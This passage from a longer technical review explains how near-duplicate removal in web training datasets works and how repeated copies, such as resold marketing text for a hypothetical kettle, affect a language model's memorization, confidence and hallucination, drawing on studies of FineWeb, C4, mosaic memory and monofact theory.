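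For some very repetitive clusters and very long documents, Reflection skipped the edit check and removed lower-ranked documents directly, because checking them all would have taken too long. Large families of sales pages are likely to be among these clusters. The shortcut removes more marketing copies, but it may also remove pages about different products that use the same template.

Some developers add a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which pieces of text have already appeared. *DataComp-LM* (2024) points out that MinHash identifies duplicates by comparing one document with another, while a Bloom filter compares each document with everything processed so far. An affiliate page assembled from ten sellers' descriptions might not resemble any one of them closely enough for MinHash to flag it, but a Bloom filter could already contain nearly all of its text. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction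 and Refinement Pipeline)*, adding a Bloom filter to MinHash improved benchmark scores significantly.

### Keeping up with new crawls

Common Crawl keeps publishing new data, and comparing all the old documents again each time takes a lot of computation. An incremental system compares new documents only with one another and with a stored index of the old ones, but that index can become very large. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a conventional MinHash index used about 6.5 kilobytes of memory per document and exceeded the 900-gibibyte limit after 174 million documents.

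PUFFER stores the band values in sorted files on disk, using 128 bytes per document, or 256 if the developer wants to be able to withdraw a dataset later. It indexed a billion documents in 1.75 hours, excluding the time to compute the signatures, and Zyphra has used it on more than 30 billion. FOLD, another system from 2026, searches a graph of similar documents that must stay in memory. Its code was not available, so Yang and colleagues tested a similar graph, which exceeded the same memory limit at 449 million documents.

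An incremental system could catch duplicates that are in different shards, because it can compare each new document with all earlier ones. But the order in which documents arrive then matters, and developers differ in which copy they keep.

| Dataset or system | Where it looks for near-duplicates | Which copy it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Within one crawl | A random one |
| Olmo 3 | Within one of 32 shards | The most recently crawled |
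| Beam | Within each group and across the mixture | The one ranked highest by source and quality |
| PUFFER | In the new release and all earlier ones | The one from the earliest release |

This choice can decide which claim ends up in a model's training data. Suppose Halden has to correct a long product page and changes "the quietest kettle" to "one of the quietest kettles". MinHash would flag the corrected page as a near-duplicate of the original. Olmo 3's rule would keep the corrected page. If the original came from an earlier release, PUFFER's rule would keep it and discard the correction as a copy.

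### Why removing more copies can leave worse text

Models trained on a version of FineWeb deduplicated across crawls scored little better than models trained without deduplication and far below models trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset. Penedo and colleagues had initially assumed that more deduplication would always be better. They started with about 36 trillion tokens of filtered English text from 96 crawls. Working backward from the newest crawl, they removed every document that matched one in the same crawl or a later one, which left 4 trillion tokens. They then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from this set and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

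To find out why, the researchers examined a 2013 crawl in which this process had removed about 90 percent of the text. They trained one model on the remaining text and another on the removed text, after deduplicating the removed text on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better on benchmarks. In the samples they read, the remaining text had more adverts, incoherent keyword lists and bad formatting. This was an impression from reading one crawl, not a count, but it is consistent with the benchmark result.

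The order of the process may explain this. A page from 2013 survived only if no later crawl contained a similar page. Useful pages often stay online for years, so crawlers save them repeatedly, while an advert for a discontinued product may disappear within months. Removing copies across crawls therefore reduced each lasting page to one copy and left the short-lived ones untouched, which raised the share of adverts in the old crawls.

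Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on a sample of this text matched those trained on RefinedWeb. The researchers also tried several lighter ways of removing the copies that remained across crawls, such as keeping one document per web address or one copy of each repeated line, but all of them made the scores worse. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that also removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

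These results don't show that the remaining copies are harmless. A page with one copy in each of the 96 crawls would appear fewer than twice, on average, in a sample of 350 billion tokens from 20 trillion, while the full dataset contains all 96 copies. A simulation by Hugging Face illustrates how sampling hides this repetition. The benchmarks also don't test knowledge of particular brands or products, so a model could learn many false advertising claims without scoring lower.

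The comparison with RefinedWeb suggests that such scores reveal little about repeated marketing. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports that the dataset's developers divided Common Crawl into 100 parts, each with a hundredth of every crawl, and deduplicated each part separately. They also removed pages whose address they had already kept from an earlier part. This removes repeated saves of the same page, but up to 100 near-copies of a listing could survive at different shops' addresses, one in each part. FineWeb does roughly the reverse. It removes copies at different shops within a crawl but keeps repeated saves from different crawls. Models trained on the two datasets had about the same average score, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

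FineWeb's process left some duplicates even within a single crawl. Salesforce searched the finished dataset for exact copies and found one page from a genealogy-records site 17,049 times. If each crawl had kept only one copy, there would be at most 96. The extra copies may remain because FineWeb's developers applied some filters after deduplication, including ones that delete individual lines. Pages that had differed only in those lines would then have become identical, with no later step to remove the copies.

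### Weighting copies instead of removing them

FineWeb's results suggest that the number of copies of a document contains some information about its quality, which is lost when only one copy is kept. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that information in *FineWeb2*, which covers more than a thousand languages other than English. They deduplicated each language across all crawls, kept one document from each cluster, and recorded the cluster's original size. They could then repeat some documents on purpose, a step they call rehydration.

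To choose the number of repetitions, they looked at how often their quality filters rejected documents from clusters of each size. In French, the filters rejected an above-average share of documents with no copies and of those with the most copies, and a smaller share of those in between. Most of the other languages they checked had the same pattern, though the cluster size with the lowest rejection rate varied. They repeated documents from that size 10 times, used documents from sizes with above-average rejection rates once, and gave the other sizes intermediate weights.

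The researchers tested this in nine languages, with a separate 1.46-billion-parameter model for each language and 350 billion training tokens. Rehydration generally improved benchmark scores substantially, even in languages where deduplication had made little difference. When they trained models on text from different cluster sizes, the results also closely matched the rejection rates.

An earlier scheme by Tang and colleagues gives the highest weights to the largest clusters. It repeats documents with 101 to 1,000 copies 8 times and those with more than 1,000 copies 10 times. In the FineWeb2 paper, Penedo and colleagues argue that this weighting is backwards, because they found that the most heavily copied text was generally of lower quality. SoftDedup, described in the first section, also gives less weight to text that resembles much of the rest of the dataset.

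All these schemes greatly reduce the influence of a large cluster. If deduplication links all 900 copies of Halden's release, the release would count 8 times under Tang and colleagues' weights. With 100 unique reviews denying the claim, a model that matched frequencies would give the claim a probability of 7 percent, compared with 90 percent without deduplication. But the release would still count 8 times as much as any single review, only because Halden had more partners to publish it.

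For Olmo 3 and Beam, developers instead set the number of repetitions by text quality. *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* describes ranking English web text with a quality classifier, keeping the best 45 percent of the tokens and repeating the highest-ranked part about twice. This schedule was about 10 percent more compute-efficient than repeating the same text uniformly. It does not depend on how widely a seller has distributed a text, though a well-written product page could still appear twice.

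### When many copies mean quality and when they mean marketing

A cluster of 50 documents might contain one encyclopedia article that a crawler saved 50 times over several years. Another cluster of the same size might contain a kettle description that 50 shops published in the same month. FineWeb2's weights depend only on cluster size, so the scheme would repeat both texts equally often. It might even favor the description, which is fluent enough to pass the quality filters and has too few copies to count as extremely repetitive.

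Copies of the same page over time are the better sign of value, because somebody has kept the page online. The 2013 experiment suggests that such text is more useful for training than text that soon disappeared. The sign is weak for commercial pages, however, since a company can keep a sales page online for as long as it sells the product.

Copies on many sites at about the same time are harder to interpret. A large cluster of pages in which names, towns and prices vary from page to page probably comes from a template, and its size reflects the number of products or shops. Developers could detect many such cases by recording how many sites and crawls each cluster covers, as well as how many documents it contains.

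Those extra counts would not distinguish a good news story from a paid press release, because both can appear on hundreds of sites within a day with only small changes in formatting. Editors at many publications chose to print the news story, though they may all have relied on one reporter, whereas a company paid to distribute the press release. To tell them apart, a developer would need to know who wrote the text and why each site published it. Neither a hash nor a cluster size contains that information.

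## Training experiments on what repetition makes a model memorize

Researchers can test how copies affect a model by training similar models on a dataset with and without them. Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each. One used C4 as released, one used C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one used C4 without repeated passages of 50 or more tokens. Each model went through its dataset about twice.

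### What the models recited

The researchers first had each model write 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens with no prompt. They counted a token as copied if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that occurs word for word in the training data. After one pass through the data, copied tokens made up 1.926 percent of the output from the model trained on the original C4. The share was 0.189 percent for the model trained without near-duplicates and 0.138 percent for the one trained without repeated passages.

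This is the basis for the paper's headline result that deduplication cuts recitation tenfold. The gap was smaller after the second pass, when the three shares were 1.571, 0.264 and 0.168 percent. The two deduplicated models may have recited more after the second pass because they had seen every document again, but that would not explain why the first model recited less.

Lee and colleagues remark that most of the memorized text tended to come from advertisements. They base this on reading the output rather than on a count, but their examples support it. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced a contractor's sales pitch, including the toll-free number, that occurs 5,497 times in C4. It also reproduced a holiday lodge's description of itself, which occurs 571 times, and a passage from a rent-to-own property site, which occurs 51 times. Another example, an advert for power washing, occurs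 only once in that exact wording, but it reads like a filled-in template, so C4 may well contain the same advert for other towns.

People rarely use a model without a prompt, so the researchers also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of real documents. The table shows the percentage of tokens that each model copied after one pass through its training data.

| Prompt taken from | Original C4 | Near-duplicates removed | Repeated passages removed |
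|---|---|---|---|
| A training document with copies | 35.88% | 3.34% | 5.71% |
| A training document without copies | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |
| A test document with copies in the training data | 16.27% | 1.61% | 0.34% |
| A test document without copies | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.03% |

The first model reproduced the rest of a repeated document more than 40 percent of the time under a looser measure that accepts close matches.

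Repeated documents made the first model copy 85 times as much as unique ones did. Some of that difference may come from the text itself, since templated pages are easy to predict. Comparing the models on the same kind of prompt largely avoids this problem, and copying falls from 35.88 to 3.34 percent when near-duplicates are removed. The remaining rate is still eight times the rate for unique documents, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the deduplication was not strict enough.

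The third row most closely matches what happens when a new reseller publishes an old product description. The models had not trained on these test documents, but the first model had trained on near-copies of them and often continued with text from its training data. The deduplicated models had an advantage here because the researchers kept the test documents and removed their copies from the training data.

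Deduplication did little harm to the models' general ability to predict text, which the researchers measured with perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. All three models had similar perplexity on C4 documents without copies. Removing repeated passages from C4 lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles by almost 3 points, even though the model had trained on less text.

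The deduplicated models did worse only on test documents that had copies in the original training data. The first model had in effect been trained on these documents. A developer who tests models on such documents may therefore choose the one that reproduces the most training text. An older model, Transformer-XL, had a perplexity of 10 on test sentences with near-copies in its training data and 24 on the others.

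### How recitation grows with the number of copies

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied how many copies of a text it takes for a model to memorize it, which comparisons of whole datasets do not show. They used GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on The Pile. They grouped passages by their number of exact copies, from 2 to about 900, and drew 1,000 passages of each length from each group. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and had it choose the most probable token at every step. They counted a passage as memorized only if the model produced all 50 missing tokens correctly.

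The share of memorized passages rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 90 to 900. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, with 150 tokens of context, the share reached 53.6 percent for passages with 100 copies.

With a trend like this, partial deduplication achieves less than one might expect from the number of pages deleted. If the straight line held exactly, cutting the Halden release from 900 copies to 180 would achieve only about a quarter of the reduction from cutting it to two. The last few hundred copies deleted matter most, and those are the near-copies that are hardest for deduplication to catch.

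Larger models and longer prompts also increased the share of passages that the models completed. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of memorized passages by 19 percentage points. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33 percent of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65 percent after 450. The sample deliberately contains far more repeated text than The Pile does, so these percentages don't measure how much of the full dataset the model could recite. Carlini and colleagues used a random sample to estimate that share at 1 percent or more.

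Larger models also predict unfamiliar text better, which could look like memorization. To check this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6 percent of the passages, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, common phrases and a few repeated tokens.

The groups still differ in more than the number of copies, because the researchers used repetition that was already in the data. For example, T5, a family of models trained on C4 to fill in missing words, memorized passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196. Many passages in the first group consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict. Sales copy full of stock phrases may likewise need fewer copies to be memorized than a technical specification, though the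 researchers did not test this.

Carlini and colleagues also tested the three models that Lee and colleagues had trained. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the model trained on everything memorized 3.6 percent, and the model trained without repeated passages memorized 1.2 percent. Deduplication reduced memorization of passages with up to about 100 copies, but not of those with more. Carlini and colleagues suspect that deduplication missed many copies of the most repeated text, because a passage can count as repeated under one definition but not another.

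This result is less reassuring than Lee and colleagues' tenfold drop, which averages over documents with any number of copies. The most widely distributed adverts have copy counts in the range where deduplication helped least. Deduplication might work better in a newer dataset, since the C4 experiment used one method at a time, while later pipelines combine several.

### Texts that a model memorizes from one copy

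A study with a different measure seems to contradict all this. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, found that deduplicating C4 left the most strongly memorized documents mostly unaffected. They define the memorization of a document x as

mem(x) = accuracy on x of models trained with x − accuracy on x of models trained without x,

with each accuracy averaged over many models. Accuracy is the share of tokens that a model guesses correctly when it has the preceding ones. To estimate the difference, the researchers took about 2.1 million documents from each of three datasets. For each dataset, they trained 400 small models, every one on a different random quarter of the documents. Any given document was then in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300.

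For a press release with 900 copies, this score would be almost zero, even if every model could recite the release perfectly. Each model's random quarter would contain about 225 of the copies, so leaving out any one page would make no noticeable difference.

Among the roughly 38,000 RealNews documents with at least one near-duplicate, those with more copies tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39). Two templated reports on stock options, which differed mainly in company names, dates and prices, scored below 0.04. A 1937 news bulletin written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65.

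Most high-scoring texts are unusual and have no copies for deduplication to remove. Deduplication deleted only about 3 percent of C4 in any case, and the researchers could still find near-duplicates among the low-scoring texts. Lee and colleagues measured how often a model repeats its training text, regardless of how many pages the text came from, while Zhang and colleagues measured how much the model depends on a single page. Deduplication can greatly reduce how often the model repeats its training text without changing how much it depends on a single page. It might even raise the score of a widely copied release, because the model would then depend on the one remaining page.

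Some sales text is memorable without repetition. A car dealer's site in C4 had high memorization scores, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the structured format of its listings, while a site with a templated page for every US zip code had very low scores. So a model might memorize a rare product's specifications from a single page.

Neither measure gives the effect of a whole marketing campaign. To find that, a researcher would have to leave all 900 pages out of training at once and compare the resulting models, using the same formula with the cluster in place of the single document.

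### Copies with a few words changed

Carlini and colleagues counted exact copies, but resellers often alter the text they copy. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much altered copies add to a model's memorization of the original.

The researchers generated artificial passages of 100 tokens each and made altered copies by replacing some tokens at random. For each passage, they flipped a coin to decide whether to include it and its altered copies in the training data or leave them all out. They then trained an existing model further on this data and used its token probabilities to guess which passages it had seen. The more accurate the guesses, the more strongly the model had memorized the passages.

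They repeated the experiment with exact copies to find how many gave the same accuracy as the altered ones. If ten altered copies had the same effect as six exact ones, each altered copy would count as 0.6 of an exact copy. Because the coin flips decided what went into training, the result, unlike Carlini and colleagues' counts, does not depend on which texts people happen to copy.

| Change to the copy | Worth, in exact copies |
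|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| 1 random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |

The ranges for replaced tokens cover four models, including Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The values for inserted tokens come from GPT-Neo 1.3B alone. According to the paper's summary, an altered copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, but that is the top of the range for light changes, not a typical value.

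The 104-word product listing from the previous section, with five words changed, differs from the original by about 5 percent, so it would probably have more than 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy. With FineWeb's settings, deduplication would miss about 205 of 900 such listings. At 0.6 each, they would strengthen the model's memorization of the original as much as 123 exact copies, assuming the rate holds for hundreds of copies and in a full training run.

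The changes also affect what a model memorizes. If every shop sets its own price, no single price is repeated often. But a reseller has little reason to edit "the quietest kettle on the market", so the slogan is the same on every page. Small edits can therefore keep deduplication from removing the copies, while the promotional claim is still repeated word for word.

An earlier paper, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), shows how few edits repeated text needs to get past a deduplication filter and still be memorized. The researchers wanted to help writers hide marked passages in their work so they could later prove a model had trained on it. Replacing four evenly spaced tokens out of about 100 was enough to avoid a filter that removes repeated runs of 50 tokens. Ten such copies were still almost as easy to detect in the model as ten exact ones. Resellers have the same effect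 unintentionally when they change a few details.

Altered copies are common even in cleaned data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a training set whose developers had removed duplicate documents. Passages with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 copies with up to 10 percent of the tokens changed, and more than 20,000 with up to half changed. Studies that count only exact copies therefore underestimate how often a model was trained on a text, and may overestimate the effect of each copy.

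Keeping the meaning made little difference. Altered copies with replacement words that fit the sentence increased memorization only marginally more than copies with random replacements. Paraphrases also seemed to help mainly through the words they shared with the original. If so, a reviewer who restates Halden's claim in entirely new words would add little to a model's ability to recite the press release.

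### Different words, same effect on training

Paraphrases may matter more for other effects of training than they do for recitation. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured how each document would change a model by computing its gradient, a list of numbers that specifies how training would adjust every parameter to make that document more probable. If two documents have gradients that point in similar directions, training on one changes the model in much the same way as training on the other.

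Researchers altered 1,000 educational web pages while trying to keep their meaning. They deleted or garbled a few words or letters, capitalized every other letter, or translated the page into Chinese, French or German. They then compared each page's gradient with that of its altered version. In weaker models, the gradients of a page and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English pages, but in more capable models they were consistently more alike. The similarity also grew during training, and larger models reached a given level of similarity in fewer steps.

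So whether two documents are duplicates depends partly on the model. A small model may learn different things from an English product page and its German translation, while a large one learns much the same thing from both. The study did not test sales text or paraphrases within one language, but international sellers publish the same description in many languages.

Kazdan and colleagues also found that semantic duplicates become more common as datasets grow. They computed embeddings for 192 million pages and measured how close each page was to its nearest neighbor in samples of different sizes. The distance shrank at a steady, predictable rate as small samples grew, but much faster once samples reached tens of millions of pages. In a dataset of AI-written text, the faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that size. This matters for commercial text if sellers use AI to write many versions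 of a product description.

It is less certain how much this repetition harms models. The researchers did not have the resources to train models capable enough to recognize semantic duplicates, so they used exact copies as a worst-case substitute. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on text drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. The smallest models did about as well with a small pool as with nearly unlimited text, but the harm from using a small pool grew quickly with model size.

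If semantic duplicates act the same way, tests on small models will make a repetitive dataset look better than it is. Developers often use such tests to choose deduplication settings, as Hugging Face did for FineWeb, and tests on a much larger model might have produced a different ranking of the options.

Shilov and colleagues found that meaning has little effect on a model's memory for exact words, while Kazdan and colleagues found that it has a growing effect on the overall direction of training. The results are compatible because a paraphrase could change what a model has learned about a kettle without helping it recite the original sentence.

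### From reciting a text to using its facts

None of these experiments tested whether a model could answer questions about the text it had memorized. FictionalQA tests that ability separately from recitation. For example, to answer "Which kettle is the quietest?", a model must produce the name after the description, but the Halden listing always gives the name first.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much training on one news article improved a model's accuracy on another. The improvement was 12 percentage points for two nearly identical reports about a book by Pope Benedict XVI, 7 for two accounts of the same ice hockey game with slightly different wording, and 4 for two reports of a turkey recall that shared only some passages. These are selected examples, and the models had only about 112 million parameters. The researchers suspected that more capable models would show such effects between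 texts with the same meaning but no shared wording. Kazdan and colleagues later found something close to this in gradients.

Kazdan and colleagues' theory suggests how training on identical copies might differ from training on paraphrases. It splits a document's gradient into a part common to all text, a part from the document's meaning, and a part from its particular wording. The meaning parts add up in both cases. The wording parts also add up when the copies are identical, but in paraphrases they point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out.

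Suppose that, leaving aside the common part, a tenth of a gradient's squared length comes from meaning and the rest from wording. For 900 identical copies, the total push toward the wording is 3 times as strong as the push toward the meaning. For 900 paraphrases, the push from the wording is only a tenth as strong as the push toward the meaning, which is unchanged. The model therefore learns as much about the claim from the paraphrases as from the copies, but far less about how to recite it.

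This calculation holds only for a model at one moment in training. As a model learns to predict a passage almost perfectly, the gradient for that passage shrinks toward zero, and the model learns very little about the wording or the claim from further identical copies. A new paraphrase would still contain words that the model fails to predict. Over a whole training run, a model might therefore learn a claim better from varied copies than from the same number of identical ones. But a gradient that reflects meaning does not prove that the model has learned a fact it can use. The theory also treats the meaning of a whole document as a single unit, so it does not separate the kettle's noise level from its price.

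Most reseller text falls between the two cases, because it keeps the manufacturer's sentences but adds a few details or a new introduction. Such pages would strengthen both the slogan's wording and its meaning. Deduplication removes identical copies more reliably than edited ones or paraphrases, so the copies that remain are more varied. By this reasoning, they do less to make a model recite an advert and more to teach it what the advert claims.

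## Theory and tests of how repetition affects calibration

Repeated copies of a claim can teach it to a model and also make the model more confident of it. Whether this improves calibration, the match between the model's probabilities and how often its statements are true, depends on which claims people repeat. One theory suggests that repetition can help, because a model is most likely to make up a kind of fact when individual facts of that kind rarely appear more than once in its training data.

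### Facts that occur once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often a calibrated model hallucinates, or produces plausible but false statements. The limit depends on monofacts, facts that occur exactly once in the training data. The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, and the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents.

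Suppose a dataset has 10,000 documents and 2,765 monofacts (facts stated in only one document), a rate of 27.65 percent. If someone hides one document at random, there is a 27.65 percent chance that its fact appears in no other document and would be new to a model trained on the rest. The next document from the same source should therefore contain a new fact about as often. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate.

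New facts make up about 27.65 percent of what the source produces, so a calibrated model must give about that much probability to statements that weren't in its training data. The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. No rule can predict these, so the model can't separate the true statements from the false ones. Because the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, they get nearly all of that probability.

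With at least 99 percent probability,

h ≥ m − c − 300F/H − 7/√n,

where h is the share of generated facts that are false, m is the monofact rate, c is miscalibration, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of documents. To compute c, one groups the statements that the model considers about equally probable. One then compares the probability the model gives each statement with the average probability of its group in the source, and takes half the sum of the differences.

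With a monofact rate of 27.65 percent and an assumed miscalibration of 5 points, at least about 22.65 percent of generated facts are false if we ignore the last two terms. The term 7/√n is about 0.02 points for a billion documents, but 7 points for 10,000, which reduces the lower bound to 15.65 percent. The other term is small only if false statements outnumber true ones by many thousands to one. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so this term is 82 points and the lower bound falls below zero.

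A later version by Kalai and colleagues works better for such facts. It covers answers to questions, including "I don't know", and replaces 300F/H with 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers, which is about half a percentage point for birthdays. If 20 percent of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts.

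Miscalibration lowers the limit. A model that only recites its training data never makes anything up, but it gives no probability to new facts, so its miscalibration is about as large as the monofact rate. Ordinary pretraining tends not to produce such a model. Kalai and colleagues explain that if a model gave too much probability to the statements it rates highest, scaling those probabilities down would make the training text more probable overall, which is what pretraining optimizes for.

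Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on facts that tend to occur more than once in the training data. Their examples include the titles of academic articles, which authors and institutions list in many places for publicity. The same reasoning applies to a kettle's capacity or wattage if hundreds of shops copy it from the manufacturer. A model might still get such facts wrong for other reasons, such as having too few parameters to store them all.

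### Repeating facts on purpose

Miao and Kearns tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; final version February 2026). They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence according to how often it followed the previous one in training. They trained these models on 10,000 film facts, each listing two actors, a film, and its director, genre and year. As they raised the monofact rate from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The hallucination rate could stay below the monofact rate without breaking the theory's limit because miscalibration also rose.

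They then gave extra weight to some training facts, which made the model overconfident about them. Doing this for 312 of the 5,000 facts halved hallucination in some cases. Doing it for every fact had no effect, because the extra counts cancel out when the model turns them into probabilities. The benefit therefore comes from repeating some facts more than others.

The researchers also fine-tuned four transformer models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. In the main example, where the monofact rate was 27.65 percent, they trained the smallest T5 model normally for two thirds of the run, then repeated 5 percent of the biographies ten times. Hallucination fell by about 40 percent. They report a significant reduction in 6 of the 8 configurations, though the significance test described in the main text compares miscalibration, not hallucination, before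 and after the change.

Miao and Kearns suggest that the repeated facts take probability away from statements the model is unsure of, among which true and false ones are hard to tell apart. They conclude that developers should not assume removing every duplicate is best.

The 40 percent figure is a poor guide to current chat models. Nearly all of them share GPT-2's basic design, and the two GPT-2 models improved by only 8 to 10 percent, even when the repetition came at the start of training. Repetition at the end made them hallucinate more.

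The reduction also applies to biographies that the models wrote freely. When the researchers asked for a specific fact, such as a named person's birthday, the T5 model's accuracy stayed roughly where it was before the repetition began, whereas it kept improving without repetition. Someone who asks an assistant a specific question might therefore be better off with the model trained without repetition.

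Later results are mixed. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) reran the bigram experiment with invented facts about people, foods and places. Including ten copies of some facts reduced hallucination only modestly, and duplicating more facts did not always reduce it further.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) reports the opposite effect in a small network trained to tell facts from non-facts. Giving facts more weight in training made the network more confident about them, but it also made the network confident about more of the non-facts, and hallucination rose sharply. The network had only about 15,000 parameters, too few to store the facts separately. The paper recommends putting more weight on rejecting false statements, which ordinary pretraining cannot do directly.

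Repeating a whole dataset can also harm calibration. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They counted a combination of elements as a monofact if it occurred in only one training example. Calibration error was about the same at every monofact rate after one pass through the data, but it rose with the monofact rate after three or five passes.

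Their work also shows a drawback of suppressing unseen statements. After one pass, models trained on more monofacts hallucinated more, but they also produced more correct formulas that were not in the training data. After three or five passes, adding monofacts no longer increased the number of these correct new formulas. A developer who uses repetition to keep a model close to its training data may lose correct new answers along with false ones.

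### Why the argument does not cover copied marketing

The theorem assumes that each training document is an independent draw from the same source. Copied sales text breaks this assumption, because one decision by Halden's press office can create 900 pages. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data contain duplicates and are not independent draws.

Deduplication does not restore independence between documents, because whether a document stays in the dataset depends on which others are there. If a developer removes every repeat, each remaining fact appears only once, so the monofact rate is 100 percent even if the crawl covered nearly every fact. So a higher monofact rate after deduplication does not show that the model will make up more facts.

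Duplicates can make the monofact rate misleading. Suppose 1,000 documents about other kettles contain 300 monofacts, a rate of 30 percent. Adding 900 copies of Halden's release cuts the rate to 16 percent (300 of 1,900), so the theorem's limit falls by almost half. But the copies contain no information about any other kettle. A model that matched the frequencies would repeat Halden's claim in 47 percent of its output, and when it wrote about other kettles, it would still make up facts as often as before. Keeping only one copy of the release would bring the rate back to about 30 percent without making any answer about those kettles worse.

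Kalai and Vempala also assume that the training data contain only true facts. They say they could drop this assumption without changing the result, and Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when the data contain errors. The lower limit therefore still holds when the data include false advertising, but it is no longer a useful guide to how often the model is wrong. In the first section's example, 900 pages support Halden's false claim and 100 contradict it. There are no monofacts, so the limit is zero, yet the model gives the claim a probability of 90 percent.

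Miao and Kearns repeated facts they knew to be true. If 5 percent of the examples in a training set get ten times the usual weight, they make up about a third of the total weight. When those examples are true, a larger share of the model's output is true. If they were false sales claims, the false share of the training text would rise from 5 percent to about a third, and the model would be more confident in those claims.

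The experiments therefore support repeating facts that someone has checked, but not keeping whatever the web repeats or assuming that a large cluster deserves extra weight. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up repeated facts too often even when they are true. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a demonstration in which Anthropic amplified one internal feature of a model, which then kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. A model trained on many accurate pages about one brand could similarly mention that brand too often without stating anything false.

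### How confidence grows with copies

Ramesh and colleagues tested how the number of copies affects a model's confidence, measured as the probability it gives to the right answer. They invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes, with each fact occurring between 1 and 60 times per pass. With ordinary training, a GPT-2 model that had already been pretrained learned even the facts that occurred once per pass, or 15 times in total.

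The model needed many more copies to learn a fact under differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one example and adds random noise. At the stricter privacy settings, it did not learn even the facts that occurred 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. However, the method does not generally protect against repeated marketing, because 900 reseller pages would normally count as 900 separate examples.

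These tests show how many copies a model needs to learn a fact that nothing in its training data contradicts. They do not measure calibration. Measuring it would require false claims as well as true ones, with different numbers of copies of each.

*Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for single tokens in LLaDA, a model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Its average confidence was 0.68 for tokens that occurred between 10 and 100 times in a fine-tuning dataset and 0.88 for those that occurred more than 100,000 times. But the most frequent tokens include words such as "the", which are easy to predict from grammar, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model becomes more confident in a claim when more websites copy it.

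### Familiar statements and true ones

People are more likely to believe a statement they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar link in three language models. They took false claims about climate change that the models had correctly called false and rewrote them in less certain language, such as "may" or "it is believed". For about a quarter of the rewritten statements, the models no longer answered that the statement was false.

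The researchers also asked each model how often people make such statements, on a scale from 1 to 100. Models were less likely to call a statement false when their estimate was higher. Each extra point multiplied the odds of a verdict other than "false" by 1.071 for GPT-4o, 1.049 for DeepSeek-v2 and 1.025 for Llama 3. An estimate 10 points higher roughly doubled the odds for GPT-4o but raised them by only 28 percent for Llama 3. For DeepSeek-v2 and Llama 3, the estimates explained very little of the variation in verdicts.

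This is weak evidence that repetition in training makes a model accept a claim, because the frequencies are the models' guesses, not counts from their training data. The wording could also affect both answers. For example, "It is believed that the climate is not changing" is a common kind of statement, and it is arguably true because some people do believe it. Phrases about belief changed the verdict in about half of cases, far more often than most other rewordings. The researchers call the study exploratory.

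*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models distinguish what is true from what sounds true. The researchers took checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training, from the open models OLMo 3 and Apertus. They first showed each checkpoint correctly labeled claims that were obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then tested it on 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and 277 items based on common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

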